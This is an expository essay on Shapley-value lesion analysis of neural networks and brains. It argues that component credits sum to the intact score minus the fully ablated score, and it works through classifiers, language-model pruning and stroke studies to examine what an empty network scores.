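# The Efficiency Axiom and the Fully Ablated Network: What Component Credits Should Add Up To

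## Sharing out a system's performance among its parts

In lesion analysis, an experimenter works out what a part of a system does by removing it and measuring how well the system performs without it. Neurologists have long drawn such inferences from patients with brain damage, geneticists delete genes and test the mutant, and researchers who study artificial neural networks silence neurons to see which abilities suffer. Network researchers call this removal ablation. Shapley-value lesion analysis uses the results to credit each part with a share of the system's performance. Its rule for sharing comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players can divide what they earn together.

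The efficiency axiom, one condition of that rule, requires the shares to add up to the performance of the intact system minus its performance with every part removed. The second number is zero for a business partnership, so it can be ignored, but for a neural network it is the score of a network with no components left, which often produces no meaningful output.

### Why one lesion at a time is not enough

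The simplest lesion study removes one part at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed how misleading that can be even in a network of 19 neurons, which they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections did almost no harm. Yet cutting one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. Neuron 0 represented the choice "no action", and the loop suppressed it. Without the loop, input from another neuron drove neuron 0 so hard that the player froze. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut that input as well, play recovered. In a list of single lesions, the loop would appear vital and the input irrelevant, and nothing would show that the loop's importance depends on the input.

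To catch such effects, an experimenter has to remove parts in combination. A system of n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, which comes to 8 for three parts, 256 for eight, and about a million for twenty. So many results are of little use until they are condensed, as *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* argues for gene deletions. The obvious summary is one score for each gene's contribution to the task, and the Shapley value is a rule for computing such a score.

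### Lesions as a cooperative game

Keinan, Sandbank, Hilgetag, Ruppin and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied the rule to neural networks under the name multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They tested it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey and on experiments that switched off regions of cats' brains by cooling them. A year later Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, extended it to yeast genes and to the neurons of a worm. They also spelled out the observation underlying the method, that a set of multiple-lesion experiments has the same form as a coalitional game.

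The players in the game are the system's components, meaning the parts that the experimenter can remove and wants to credit. A coalition S is a set of components that stay intact while the experimenter removes all the others. (In stroke research, as *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* explains, a coalition consists of the brain regions that the stroke spared.) The score v(S) is the system's measured performance with only the components in S working. N is the full set of components, and v(N) is the intact score. ∅ is the empty set, and v(∅) is the empty score, the performance with every component removed.

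The game does not restrict what counts as a component or a performance. Kaufman and colleagues studied two systems. In the first, the components were five yeast genes, and the score was the proportion of colonies that survived ultraviolet light, relative to normal yeast. In the second, the components were eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and the score was the number of times the animal reached a chemical attractant minus the number of times it reached a control spot on the opposite side of the plate. Usually, only some of the coalitions have been scored. Kaufman and colleagues had scores for 21 of the 32 coalitions for the yeast and 31 of the 256 for the worm, and trained a statistical predictor to fill in the rest.

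In a made-up example, an image classifier with three components, A, B and C, sorts pictures into ten equally common classes. Its score is its accuracy in percentage points, so blind guessing scores 10. The eight coalitions score as follows.

| Intact components | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 10 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A and C | 40 |
| A and B | 70 |
| A, B and C | 94 |

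Component A evidently supplies something that B and C need, since neither helps without it. A doesn't help on its own either. How much of the classifier's performance should we credit to each component?

Two simple ways of assigning credit give the wrong total. The first, leave-one-out, credits each component with the drop in score when it alone is removed from the intact classifier. That gives A 84 points, B 54 and C 24, for a total of 162, far more than the classifier ever scores. The game theorist Hart notes that such amounts in general do not sum to v(N). The second credits each component with what it adds to the empty classifier, which gives all three nothing.

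### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value falls between these answers. It averages a component's marginal contributions, where the marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S is the change in score when i joins, v(S with i) minus v(S). If we build the classifier up from nothing by adding components one at a time, we can credit each component with the change in score when it is added. That change depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

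| Order of adding | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 24 | 84 |
| B, C, A | 84 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 54 | 0 | 84 |
| C, B, A | 84 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Average | 43 | 28 | 13 | 84 |

The Shapley values are 43 for A, 28 for B and 13 for C. Many orders lead through the same coalition, and collecting them gives the usual formula. For a component i in a system of n components,

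φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. It amounts to drawing the size of the coalition first, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then drawing a coalition of that size. With three components the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single component and 1/3 for the other two together, so A receives 0/3 + 60/6 + 30/6 + 84/3, which is 43 again. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the quantity as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

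For larger systems, researchers don't run through all n! orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged over 1,000 random orders, after checking that a larger sample gave consistent results.

### Four axioms

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a proof that averaging over orders is the only rule for dividing the proceeds of a game that meets a short list of conditions. Modern presentations give four conditions.

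Symmetry requires that two components that make the same difference to every coalition get the same credit. The null-component condition requires that a component get zero credit if it never changes the score, whichever other components are intact. Additivity requires that if a score is the sum of two performance measures, each component's credit for that score is the sum of its credits for the two measures. Efficiency requires the credits of all components to sum to a fixed total, which game theorists write as v(N).

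Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, calls the case for the other three convincing and allows that some may disagree with additivity. For lesion work the doubts fall differently. Additivity is easy to live with when the score is accuracy, because accuracy on a test set is an average over images, and the axiom then says only that a component's overall credit is the average of its credits image by image. It is efficiency, which seems hardly to need a defence when the players are dividing money, that causes the trouble. (The names can mislead here. Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for the requirement that the credits sum to the network's overall performance, which is efficiency.)

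*The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture notes by Narahari (2012), breaks a game into simple pieces to prove that only one rule meets the conditions. In each piece, a particular group of players earns one unit if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Symmetry, efficiency and the null-player condition determine the credits in each piece: the members of the group split the unit equally and outsiders get nothing. Every game is a weighted sum of these pieces in exactly one way, so linearity, a version of additivity, then determines the credits for the whole game.

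The classifier's score can be divided in the same way. The classifier gains 60 points when A and B are both intact, gains 30 when A and C are, and loses 6 when all three are, because B and C overlap a little. Splitting each amount equally among the components involved gives A 30 + 15 − 2 = 43, B 30 − 2 = 28 and C 15 − 2 = 13. These credits add up to 84, but the intact classifier scores 94. It scores the other 10 points even when every component is ablated, so they belong to the empty coalition and are not credited to any component.

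### Why the credits sum to 84

The table of orders shows the same thing from another side, since every row sums to 84. Take the order A, B, C and write out the three gains:

(v(A) − v(∅)) + (v(AB) − v(A)) + (v(ABC) − v(AB)).

The scores v(A) and v(AB) are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, leaving v(ABC) − v(∅) = 94 − 10 = 84. This is called a telescoping sum. Each step begins where the previous one ended, so for any number of components and any scores, the gains along any order add up to v(N) − v(∅). The average over all orders therefore has the same total, and so does the average over any sample of orders. Sampling 1,000 orders, or ten, makes the credits for individual components less precise but doesn't change their sum, as long as each coalition keeps one fixed score.

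Textbooks nevertheless give the total as v(N), with nothing subtracted, because they define a game so that v(∅) = 0. Shapley's own theory includes this condition, and his original axioms depend on it. According to Narahari, those axioms were symmetry, linearity and a "carrier" axiom. A carrier is a set of players that contains everyone who affects a coalition's worth, and the axiom says that the members of any carrier divide the whole worth v(N) among themselves. This covers both efficiency and the zero for null players. To show that a player outside the carrier earns nothing alone, Narahari equates that player's worth with the worth of the empty coalition, which is zero. Some authors give the empty set no worth at all; Kalai (2007), in a survey of coalitional games, counts only nonempty sets of players as coalitions.

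This is the natural choice for Shapley's players, who are people or firms. A coalition's worth is what its members can get by cooperating. When nobody takes part, nobody earns anything, so there is no need to measure the empty coalition's worth.

In a lesion experiment, v(∅) is measured like the other scores, by removing every component and running the system. The classifier above still gets one picture in ten right with everything removed. If the credits must add up to v(N), the axioms conflict. For example, if a classifier is so badly trained that it scores 10 whichever components are removed, all its components are null and must get zero credit, yet their credits must sum to 10. Using v(N) − v(∅) as the total removes the conflict, because the total is then zero.

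Lesion researchers have not always subtracted the fully lesioned network's score. Kaufman and colleagues adopted the definition, including its assumption that v(∅) = 0, and then rescaled their credits to sum to one. But they studied only eight of the worm's sixteen pairs of chemosensory neurons, so a worm that has lost all eight might still reach some attractants. Fakhar and Hilgetag write that the credits in their Space Invaders network sum to the intact score, 337 on average, and that a component with a Shapley value of 80 therefore accounts for 23% of the performance. That would be right if the fully lesioned network scored zero, but a player that picks its moves at random scores 148 in this game. If the fully lesioned network also scored 148, the credits would sum to 189, and the same 80 would be 42% of the total.

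One of their own checks supports this. They repeated the analysis on a "blinded" network and found, as they had expected, that no component contributed anything. Their two control networks, one fed noise and the other with shuffled connection weights, had averaged 175 and 129 points, so a blinded network can score well above zero while its components get no credit. The credits therefore add up to the difference between the network's intact and fully ablated scores, which are about the same here, and not to its intact score.

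Once v(∅) has been measured, Shapley's rule divides the difference between the intact score and the empty one among the components, but whether that difference means anything remains open. The classifier scores 10 points with all its components removed, and it is not obvious what that score measures or why the credits for A, B and C should add up to exactly the 84 points above it.

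## What a network does when every component is removed

The meaning of an empty score depends on what the system outputs once every component is removed. Sometimes the output is undefined. More often the system produces an output, but one that depends on incidental details of its training or software. Nobody can put a living brain in that state and test it.

An undefined output usually results from how the components were removed. Suppose a classifier has a single hidden layer of 200 neurons. If the experimenter deletes the layer, the output layer doesn't receive the 200 numbers it needs, and the program stops with an error. If the experimenter sets the 200 numbers to zero instead, the program runs. A score can be undefined even when the output is not. Precision, the share of a system's positive calls that are correct, is zero divided by zero for a system that never makes a positive call.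 In either case v(∅) doesn't exist, and the credits have no total until the experimenter changes the procedure or the score. Silencing components instead of deleting them usually gives v(∅) a value, but that value is hard to interpret.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied Shapley-value lesion analysis to small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons and got more than 90% of the digits right. They removed a neuron by setting its activation to zero. They credited each neuron with a share of the overall accuracy and of the accuracy on each of the ten digits.

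The behaviour of the fully ablated network follows from this design. For each digit d, the output layer computes a number

z(d) = Σ w(d, j) h(j) + b(d),

where h(j) is the activation of hidden neuron j, w(d, j) is the weight of its connection to digit d, and b(d) is a constant called the bias, which the network learns in training. The network names the digit with the largest z(d). When every h(j) is zero, z(d) equals b(d), and the picture no longer has any influence. The network names the digit with the largest bias, whatever it is shown. If the output layer has no biases, all ten numbers are zero and the software's rule for breaking ties picks the digit.

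A network that gives the same answer for every picture has an overall accuracy of about 10%, the same as random guessing, but its accuracy is not spread evenly across the digits. If it always answers 3, it gets all the 3s right and everything else wrong. A hypothetical network might be 95% accurate on every digit when intact and answer 3 for every picture when all its components are removed.

| | Accuracy on 3s | Accuracy on each other digit | Overall accuracy |
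|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| All hidden neurons at zero | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of the neurons' credits | −5 | 95 | 85 |

The intact network recognises 3s as well as it recognises other digits, yet its neurons' credits for 3s add up to −5. The sum for the default digit can never be above zero, because the fully ablated network calls every picture a 3 and so already gets every 3 right. If the intact network misses even one 3, at least one neuron must get negative credit for 3s, however useful all the neurons are. Together, the neurons let the network recognise other digits while still recognising 3s, but accuracy on 3s doesn't measure the improvement on other digits.

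Dixit and colleagues state the efficiency axiom as a sum to the intact score, which would be 95 for every digit here. They found that some neurons in networks trained without regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) had negative credits for certain digits, and took this as a sign that such networks allocate their functions poorly. That may be right, but for the default digit the arithmetic alone makes some credits negative.

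Their measure of how widely a network spreads the work on a digit has a similar weakness, because it squares the credits and so loses their signs. The measure was highest for 9 and lowest for 1, which they explain by the complexity of the shapes. A default digit would get its value from credits that largely cancel each other. Since the biases differ each time a network is trained, the default probably varied over the ten networks they trained for each setting, and the effect may have averaged out.

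### Chance level long before the network is empty

A network can score as low as it would with every component removed, even when most of its components are intact. Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 neurons with the highest credits from their 200-neuron networks. The networks trained with regularisation dropped to chance, although 160 of their neurons remained. When Dixit and colleagues instead removed those 160 and kept the top 40, accuracy didn't drop. The networks trained without regularisation spread the work across more neurons and still got 50% right after losing their top 40.

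The same happened in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses two of them for every token (a word or piece of a word). Dixit and colleagues treated the 256 experts as components and estimated their credits for arithmetic, among other tasks, from 1,000 random orders. They then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, where it normally gets about 65% right. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest credits lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing the 40 with the highest credits reduced accuracy to zero, although 216 experts remained.

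The floor here is zero, compared with 10% for the digit classifier, because the model has to write out a number instead of choosing from a short list of answers. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "yes" scores the share of questions whose answer is "yes". The form of the test therefore determines much of the empty score, as does the choice of what counts as a component. With all 256 experts removed, Mixtral still has its attention layers, which carry information between tokens, so v(∅) is the score of those layers without experts.

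Which components are removed matters more than how many. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that a particular skill depends on, specifically its attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. It reports that silencing five well-chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a thousand, cut its GSM8K performance by about 41%, while silencing five random heads cut it by about 6%.

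Some researchers leave out the nearly empty states because the network collapses so early. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated Shapley values for the parts of three language models, counting each layer's attention and feed-forward parts separately. Removing a single part could reduce a model to random guessing, and nearly all the parts with this effect were in the first two layers. Zhang and colleagues argue that once many parts are missing, adding one more changes nothing, because the model guesses at random with or without it. They therefore never removed more than four parts at a time. They accept that this makes the credits too large, since it drops many contributions that are close to zero, but maintain that the ranking stays accurate. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025)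 avoids nearly empty models for a related reason, and calculates each layer's credit from a window of neighbouring layers.

The argument holds for coalitions that are already at chance. But a model that has lost four of its 64 parts may be far from chance, and the shortcut also leaves out any large gains between that point and chance. The credits also no longer add up to the model's performance above chance, because every order now starts from a model that lacks only four parts and the telescoping sum never reaches v(∅). Zhang and colleagues report that the top three parts account for 29% of the Shapley values in Llama 3 8B and 37% in Llama 3 70B, but these are shares of the sum of the truncated credits, not of the model's performance above chance.

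### A transformer reduced to its embeddings

Language models of the transformer type do not fall silent when they lose all their layers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Every attention layer and every feed-forward layer then computes something from the current numbers and adds the result to them, so that

h(after) = h(before) + layer(h(before)).

If a layer's output is zero, h passes through unchanged. With every layer silenced, the embedding travels straight to the last step, which turns h into a probability for each possible next token. The stripped model therefore computes

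p = softmax( W × norm(h₀) ),

where h₀ is the embedding, norm is a rescaling step, W is the matrix that assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) uses this formula, known as the logit lens, to read predictions from the intermediate layers of the language model GPT-2. Applied before the first layer, it gives the output of the fully ablated model.

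With every layer removed, the network's output depends only on the current token and, in GPT-2, its position. Earlier tokens can't affect it, because only attention moves information between positions. A model trained without layers could at best learn how likely each token is to follow another. If the layers are removed after training, the output need not reflect even those probabilities, because the unembedding never received a bare embedding during training.

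With every component removed, a network would probably either make a meaningless prediction or repeat its input token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the logit lens often gives gibberish or a very spread-out prediction in early layers, because the activations there are not yet in the form that the last step expects. Repetition is likely in models such as GPT-2, which uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, so a bare embedding tends to match its own token best. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) documents this effect in Mamba, a non-transformer language model that also shares the matrix. Mamba's earliest layers decoded to the input token, and the predictions there were much worse than those of RWKV-v4, which has two separate matrices.

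The stripped model's score depends heavily on whether it spreads its probability over many tokens or predicts a repeat of the current one. Researchers usually score a language model by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose a stripped model instead gives 99% to a repeat of the current token and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest. Whenever the next token is different, the loss is ln(100 × 50,256), or 15.4 nats. If one token in a hundred is a repeat, the average loss is about 15.3 nats, far worse than the loss from spreading probability evenly.

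With an intact loss of 3 nats, the credits would then sum to 12.3 nats instead of 7.8. The extra 4.5 nats are credit for stopping the model from repeating itself, which a model could do without any knowledge of the language. No component causes the repetition, so none receives negative credit for it.

Some uninformed predictions are worse than others, as tests of sparse autoencoders show. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of features, and tests often compare the resulting loss with the loss after replacing that state, halfway through the model, with zeros. When every position holds the same zeros, the later layers make the same prediction for any text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the loss with zeros as the bottom of its scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests GPT-2 with both zeros and the state's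 average value. Its smallest autoencoder raised the loss by 8.5% of the rise that zeros cause and 12.4% of the rise that the average causes. Zeros therefore raised the loss about one and a half times as much as the average did, although neither gave the later layers any information about the text.

Performance can fall unevenly as components are removed. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), silencing any one of three attention layers in the language model Pythia-2.8B moved its loss from 1.97 to no more than 2.04. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), silencing four selected heads of the sixteen in a transformer's first layer cut its accuracy on a test task from 84% to 15%, and silencing all sixteen cut it only to 13%. The loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 1.82 with the four heads silenced and to 3.96 with all sixteen silenced. Removing four heads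 brought accuracy almost to its floor but caused only a small part of the increase in loss, so the point at which a network counts as empty depends on the score used.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats the layers of language models as players and uses approximate Shapley values to decide which layers to delete. The table compares its choice of layers with that of ShortGPT, an older method that scores each layer separately. The results are for LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on a standard collection of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

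| Layers deleted | Perplexity, ShortGPT's choice | Loss in nats | Perplexity, choice of Ding and colleagues | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 3.72 | 35 | 3.55 |
| 6 | 119 | 4.78 | 46 | 3.83 |
| 9 | 2,714 | 7.91 | 70 | 4.25 |
| 12 | 46,630 | 10.75 | 174 | 5.16 |

This model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so spreading probability evenly over them would give a loss of 11.8 nats. ShortGPT's version came within about a nat of that, even though it kept 20 of its 32 layers. The other version kept just as many layers and still worked as a language model, though it was damaged. Ding and colleagues score a model as its original perplexity divided by its perplexity after pruning, which puts all very high perplexities close to zero. A perplexity of 46,630 gives a score below 0.001, and a model with no layers would also score close to zero, whether it spreads its probability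 across many tokens or repeats itself.

### Patients who have lost everything

No stroke patient has lost every brain region. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* used data from 148 patients on eight regions in each hemisphere. Only 37 of the 256 possible combinations of damaged and intact regions occurred in the left hemisphere, and 40 in the right. As in the yeast and worm studies, a trained model predicted the missing scores, including the one for damage to all eight regions.

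The researchers checked the predictions by holding back one patient at a time. The patients' real scores ranged from 0 to 21 on a standard scale of stroke severity. Just over half of the predicted scores fell within three points of the real one, compared with about a third when scores were randomly shuffled. This check covers only the kinds of damage that patients actually had, so it doesn't test the predicted score with everything lesioned.

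The definition of "everything lesioned" is also a choice. Real lesions are partial, so the study counted a region as lesioned if its damage exceeded the median among patients with damage there. The empty coalition is then a severe stroke, with above-median damage in all eight regions of one hemisphere and the other hemisphere intact, rather than the absence of a brain. When the researchers trained the model on the raw percentages of damage instead, an empty coalition meant complete destruction of the eight regions. The new ranking of the regions by credit had little relation to the original one, with rank correlations of −0.21 for the left hemisphere and −0.05 for the right. The change in training also altered the predictions for many other combinations, so the empty score may account for little of the difference.

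Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, studied 272 patients using a finer map of 150 regions and nerve tracts. They added a 151st player, the "rest of the brain", to capture contributions from anything outside the map. With this player included, v(∅) is the score when the whole brain is removed. For the worms, which had no such player, v(∅) was whatever the regions outside the study could still do. Toba and colleagues ran the analysis repeatedly, each time moving the least important regions into the rest of the brain, until they had the smallest set of regions for which the rest of the brain had no significant credit. The regions with the strongest credits were all in the right hemisphere and included the corticospinal tract, the main pathway for voluntary movement.

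The study measured movement of the left arm and leg. No clinic can test a patient without a brain, but hardly anyone would dispute the patient's score, because a person with no working brain can't move either limb. That score is less arbitrary than the digit classifier's with every component removed, even though anyone can run the classifier.

The weak point is the prediction. Toba and colleagues reduced each patient's score to normal or impaired and trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict it. A random forest can't extrapolate to a brain that is entirely gone, and can only treat it like the most similar patients in the training data. Its predictions for patients held out of training were 95% correct, against 80% for shuffled scores. But only 30 of the 272 patients had a weakness on the left side, so a model that labeled everyone normal would have been right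 89% of the time. Assigning the known floor score to the fully removed brain would be safer than relying on the forest's prediction.

### Empty states with a plain meaning

Some networks can be run with every component removed and still give a meaningful output. Dixit and colleagues analysed a network that draws faces, with 1,987 filters as its components. The score v(S) is the set of 32 pictures that the network draws with only the filters in S working, rather than a measure of quality, and each filter gets a separate credit for every pixel. Removing a filter sets its output to zero, and removing all of them makes every pixel zero, which gives a blank picture. The credits at each pixel therefore add up to its value in the finished picture minus its value in the blank one, which is zero.

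The difference between the full image and the blank one is a natural total to divide among the filters, but what counts as blank depends on a convention. Zero is mid-grey on the scale that such networks commonly use, so a black background also counts as something the filters produced. The image can also go blank before every filter is removed. The three filters in the last layer produce its red, green and blue, so removing them leaves it blank whatever the other 1,984 do.

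Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, asked how strongly each region of the human brain influences every other region. They simulated 219 regions linked by connections that brain scans had mapped. In their main model, the activity x of region i changes according to

τ dx(i)/dt = −x(i) + g Σ W(i, j) x(j) + σ ξ(i).

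The first term makes activity decay at a speed set by τ, the sum adds signals from other regions through the connections W with a strength set by g, and the last term is random noise with a strength set by σ. To measure how the other regions influence a target region, Fakhar and colleagues silenced combinations of them by setting all their connections to zero, and recorded the target's activity.

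With every other region cut off, the sum disappears and the target keeps only the decay and its own noise. Its remaining activity, which is not zero, is what the region does when left alone. As long as the simulation feeds the target the same noise in every run, the credits of the other regions add up, at each moment, to the difference between the target's activity in the network and its activity in isolation. That difference is the combined influence of the other regions, which the study was designed to divide among them.

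The same interpretation works when an isolated region is quite active. In another model by Fakhar and colleagues, each region is an oscillator, and with the settings they chose, it keeps oscillating without any connections. They also note that when a study can't observe every source of influence, the contribution of the unobserved sources appears as an extra term alongside the credits.

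## How the empty network's score enters each component's credit

In a system of n components, the fully ablated network's score, v(∅), enters each component's credit only through the term −v(∅)/n. Its effect on the credits is therefore limited and exactly predictable, however strangely the ablated network behaves.

### One nth of the empty score

In Shapley's formula, the credit of component i is a weighted sum of gains, v(S with i) − v(S), over the coalitions S that don't contain i. The empty network's score appears only in the gain for the empty coalition, where it is subtracted. The weight of S is the share of orders in which exactly its members come before i, as *Compositional RL* (2026) also notes in measuring how much each language model adds to a team of models. For the empty coalition, these are the (n − 1)! orders out of n! in which i comes first, so the weight is 1/n.

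Suppose the empty score rises by d while every other score stays the same. Every credit then falls by d/n, and the total falls by d, as the efficiency axiom requires. Since the shift is the same for all components, their ranking and the differences between their credits don't change. (This holds only if the empty score changes alone. A new reference state for removed components changes the scores of most coalitions, and the ranking can change with them.)

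The intact score has the same weight with the opposite sign, because each component comes last in 1/n of the orders. Collecting the two terms gives

φ(i) = ( v(N) − v(∅) ) / n + r(i),

where r(i) depends only on the scores of partly intact systems, and the r(i) of all components add up to zero. For the classifier with components A, B and C, the equal share is 84/3 = 28 points. Its credits of 43, 28 and 13 are 28 plus 15, plus 0 and minus 15. So the total that the efficiency axiom prescribes is split evenly, and the partly ablated networks alone determine which components get more than an even share.

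*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* reports a puzzling result for stroke patients. Training the predictor on raw percentages of damage gave a ranking of brain regions that had little relation to the original one. An error in the predicted score for a fully lesioned hemisphere cannot have caused this, because it shifts the credit of all eight regions equally, by an eighth of the error, and leaves the ranking unchanged. The new ranking must have come from the predictions for partial damage.

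The shares and signs of the credits are less robust to changes in the empty score. The table shows the classifier's credits for three empty scores, with the other seven scores unchanged. An empty score of 55 is unrealistic for ten equally common classes, but it shows how a credit can change sign.

| Empty score | Credit of A | Credit of B | Credit of C | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
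| 0 | 46.3 | 31.3 | 16.3 | 94 | 49% |
| 10 (measured) | 43 | 28 | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 55 | 28 | 13 | −2 | 39 | 72% |

An error in the empty network's score doesn't shrink relative to the credits as the system grows. With 10,000 components, an error of 10 points shifts each credit by 0.001 points. But if the total is 84 points, the average credit is 0.0084, so the error is still about 12% of it. The error matters most for components with credits near zero, where a tiny shift can make a harmful component look useful.

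Some researchers use the sign of a component's credit to decide whether to remove it. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) estimated credits for the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and removed the heads whose credits were negative with high confidence. On a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, removing between four and nine heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by up to 3.7 points. Blind guessing scores about 33% on such a test. In a full Shapley calculation, treating an empty network's score as 0 when it is really 33 would add 0.23 points to every head's credit, so heads with slightly negative credits would not be removed.

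### Why the credits cannot sum to the intact score

The conflict between the null-component condition and a total of v(N) is not confined to useless networks such as the classifier that always scores 10. Any score can be split into two parts:

v(S) = ( v(S) − v(∅) ) + v(∅).

The score v(S) is the sum of two parts, v(S) − v(∅) and v(∅). The second part is the same for every coalition, so every component is null in it and gets zero credit. The first part is zero for the empty coalition and v(N) − v(∅) for the intact system. If credits always sum to the intact score, the credits for the first part sum to v(N) − v(∅). By additivity, the credits for the whole score must have the same sum, but they must also sum to v(N), which is possible only when v(∅) = 0.

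In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) assign credit to the filters of image-recognition networks, units that each respond to some visual pattern. They make both of the conflicting demands, that the credits sum to V(N) and that a filter that never matters gets zero. The contradiction appears in one case of their proof that only one rule meets their conditions. Like Narahari's, their proof builds each score from simple games, one for every set of filters. In each game, the members of the set split one unit equally if all of them are intact.

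One of these sets is the empty set. Its game is worth 1 for every coalition, because every coalition contains the empty set, but the set has no members to receive that 1. The weight of this game in the overall score is V(∅). Ghorbani and Zou's final formula correctly leaves this game out, so the credits sum to V(N) − V(∅), and the total they state is wrong.

The same assumption can hide in other axioms. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), which credits the inputs of a network instead of its components, states the efficiency axiom correctly, with v(∅) subtracted. But it also has an axiom about "dummy" players, which add the same amount to every coalition. It defines them by

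v(S with i) = v(S) + v({i})

for every S without i. When S is empty, this becomes v({i}) = v(∅) + v({i}), which is possible only if v(∅) = 0. With any other empty score, no player meets the definition and the axiom applies to nothing. Replacing v({i}) by v({i}) − v(∅) repairs it, and the dummy's credit then becomes v({i}) − v(∅) as well.

### Setting one score to zero, or shifting them all

There are two ways to give the empty coalition a score of zero, and only subtracting v(∅) from every score leaves the credits unchanged. For the classifier, the eight scores become 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 30, 60 and 84. Each gain is the difference between two scores that have both dropped by 10, so no gain or credit changes. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives this as its reason for assuming an empty score of zero without loss of generality. Held and Yang measure the accuracy with all heads removed and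 subtract it from every accuracy they measure. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) does the same with a network's output when all its inputs are masked.

It is harmful to set the empty score to zero and keep the other seven scores as measured. Game theorists require v(∅) = 0, and *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) includes this condition in its definition of a game. A lesion experimenter who copies the condition without shifting the other scores creates a false jump from 0 to 10 between the empty classifier and any classifier with a single component. The first component in each order gets credit for that jump, whatever it does.

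Treating the empty network's score as zero gives every component v(∅)/n too much credit. For example, if we add to the classifier a fourth component, D, that never affects the output, D gets a credit of v(∅)/4 instead of 0.

| How the empty score is treated | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the measured 10 | 43 | 28 | 13 | 0 | 84 |
| 10 subtracted from all scores | 43 | 28 | 13 | 0 | 84 |
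| Empty score alone set to 0 | 45.5 | 30.5 | 15.5 | 2.5 | 94 |

D comes first in a quarter of the orders and is credited with 10 points each time, so it gets 2.5 points even though it does nothing. The credits now sum to the intact score, but they violate the null-component condition. They also depend on how many idle components the experimenter counts. This method gave A 46.3 points before D was added and gives it 45.5 now. With 97 idle components beside A, B and C, each idle component would get 0.1 points, and together they would get 9.7 of the 10 points that the classifier scores by guessing.

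*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* sets the empty score to zero in this way. Its worked example scores a three-layer model by accuracy and assumes that accuracy is zero when all the layers are removed, since the model then "cannot function normally". On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model with no layers could still get about 25% right, and the assumption would then add 8.3 percentage points to each layer's credit.

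Mistakenly treating the empty network's score as zero would hardly matter in the experiments, where a model's score is one divided by its perplexity. LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, has a perplexity of 5.68 when intact, which gives a score of 0.176. One badly pruned version in the same experiments has a perplexity of about 48,000, which gives a score of about 0.00002. If a model without layers scores about the same as the pruned version, treating its score as zero changes each layer's credit by less than 0.000001.

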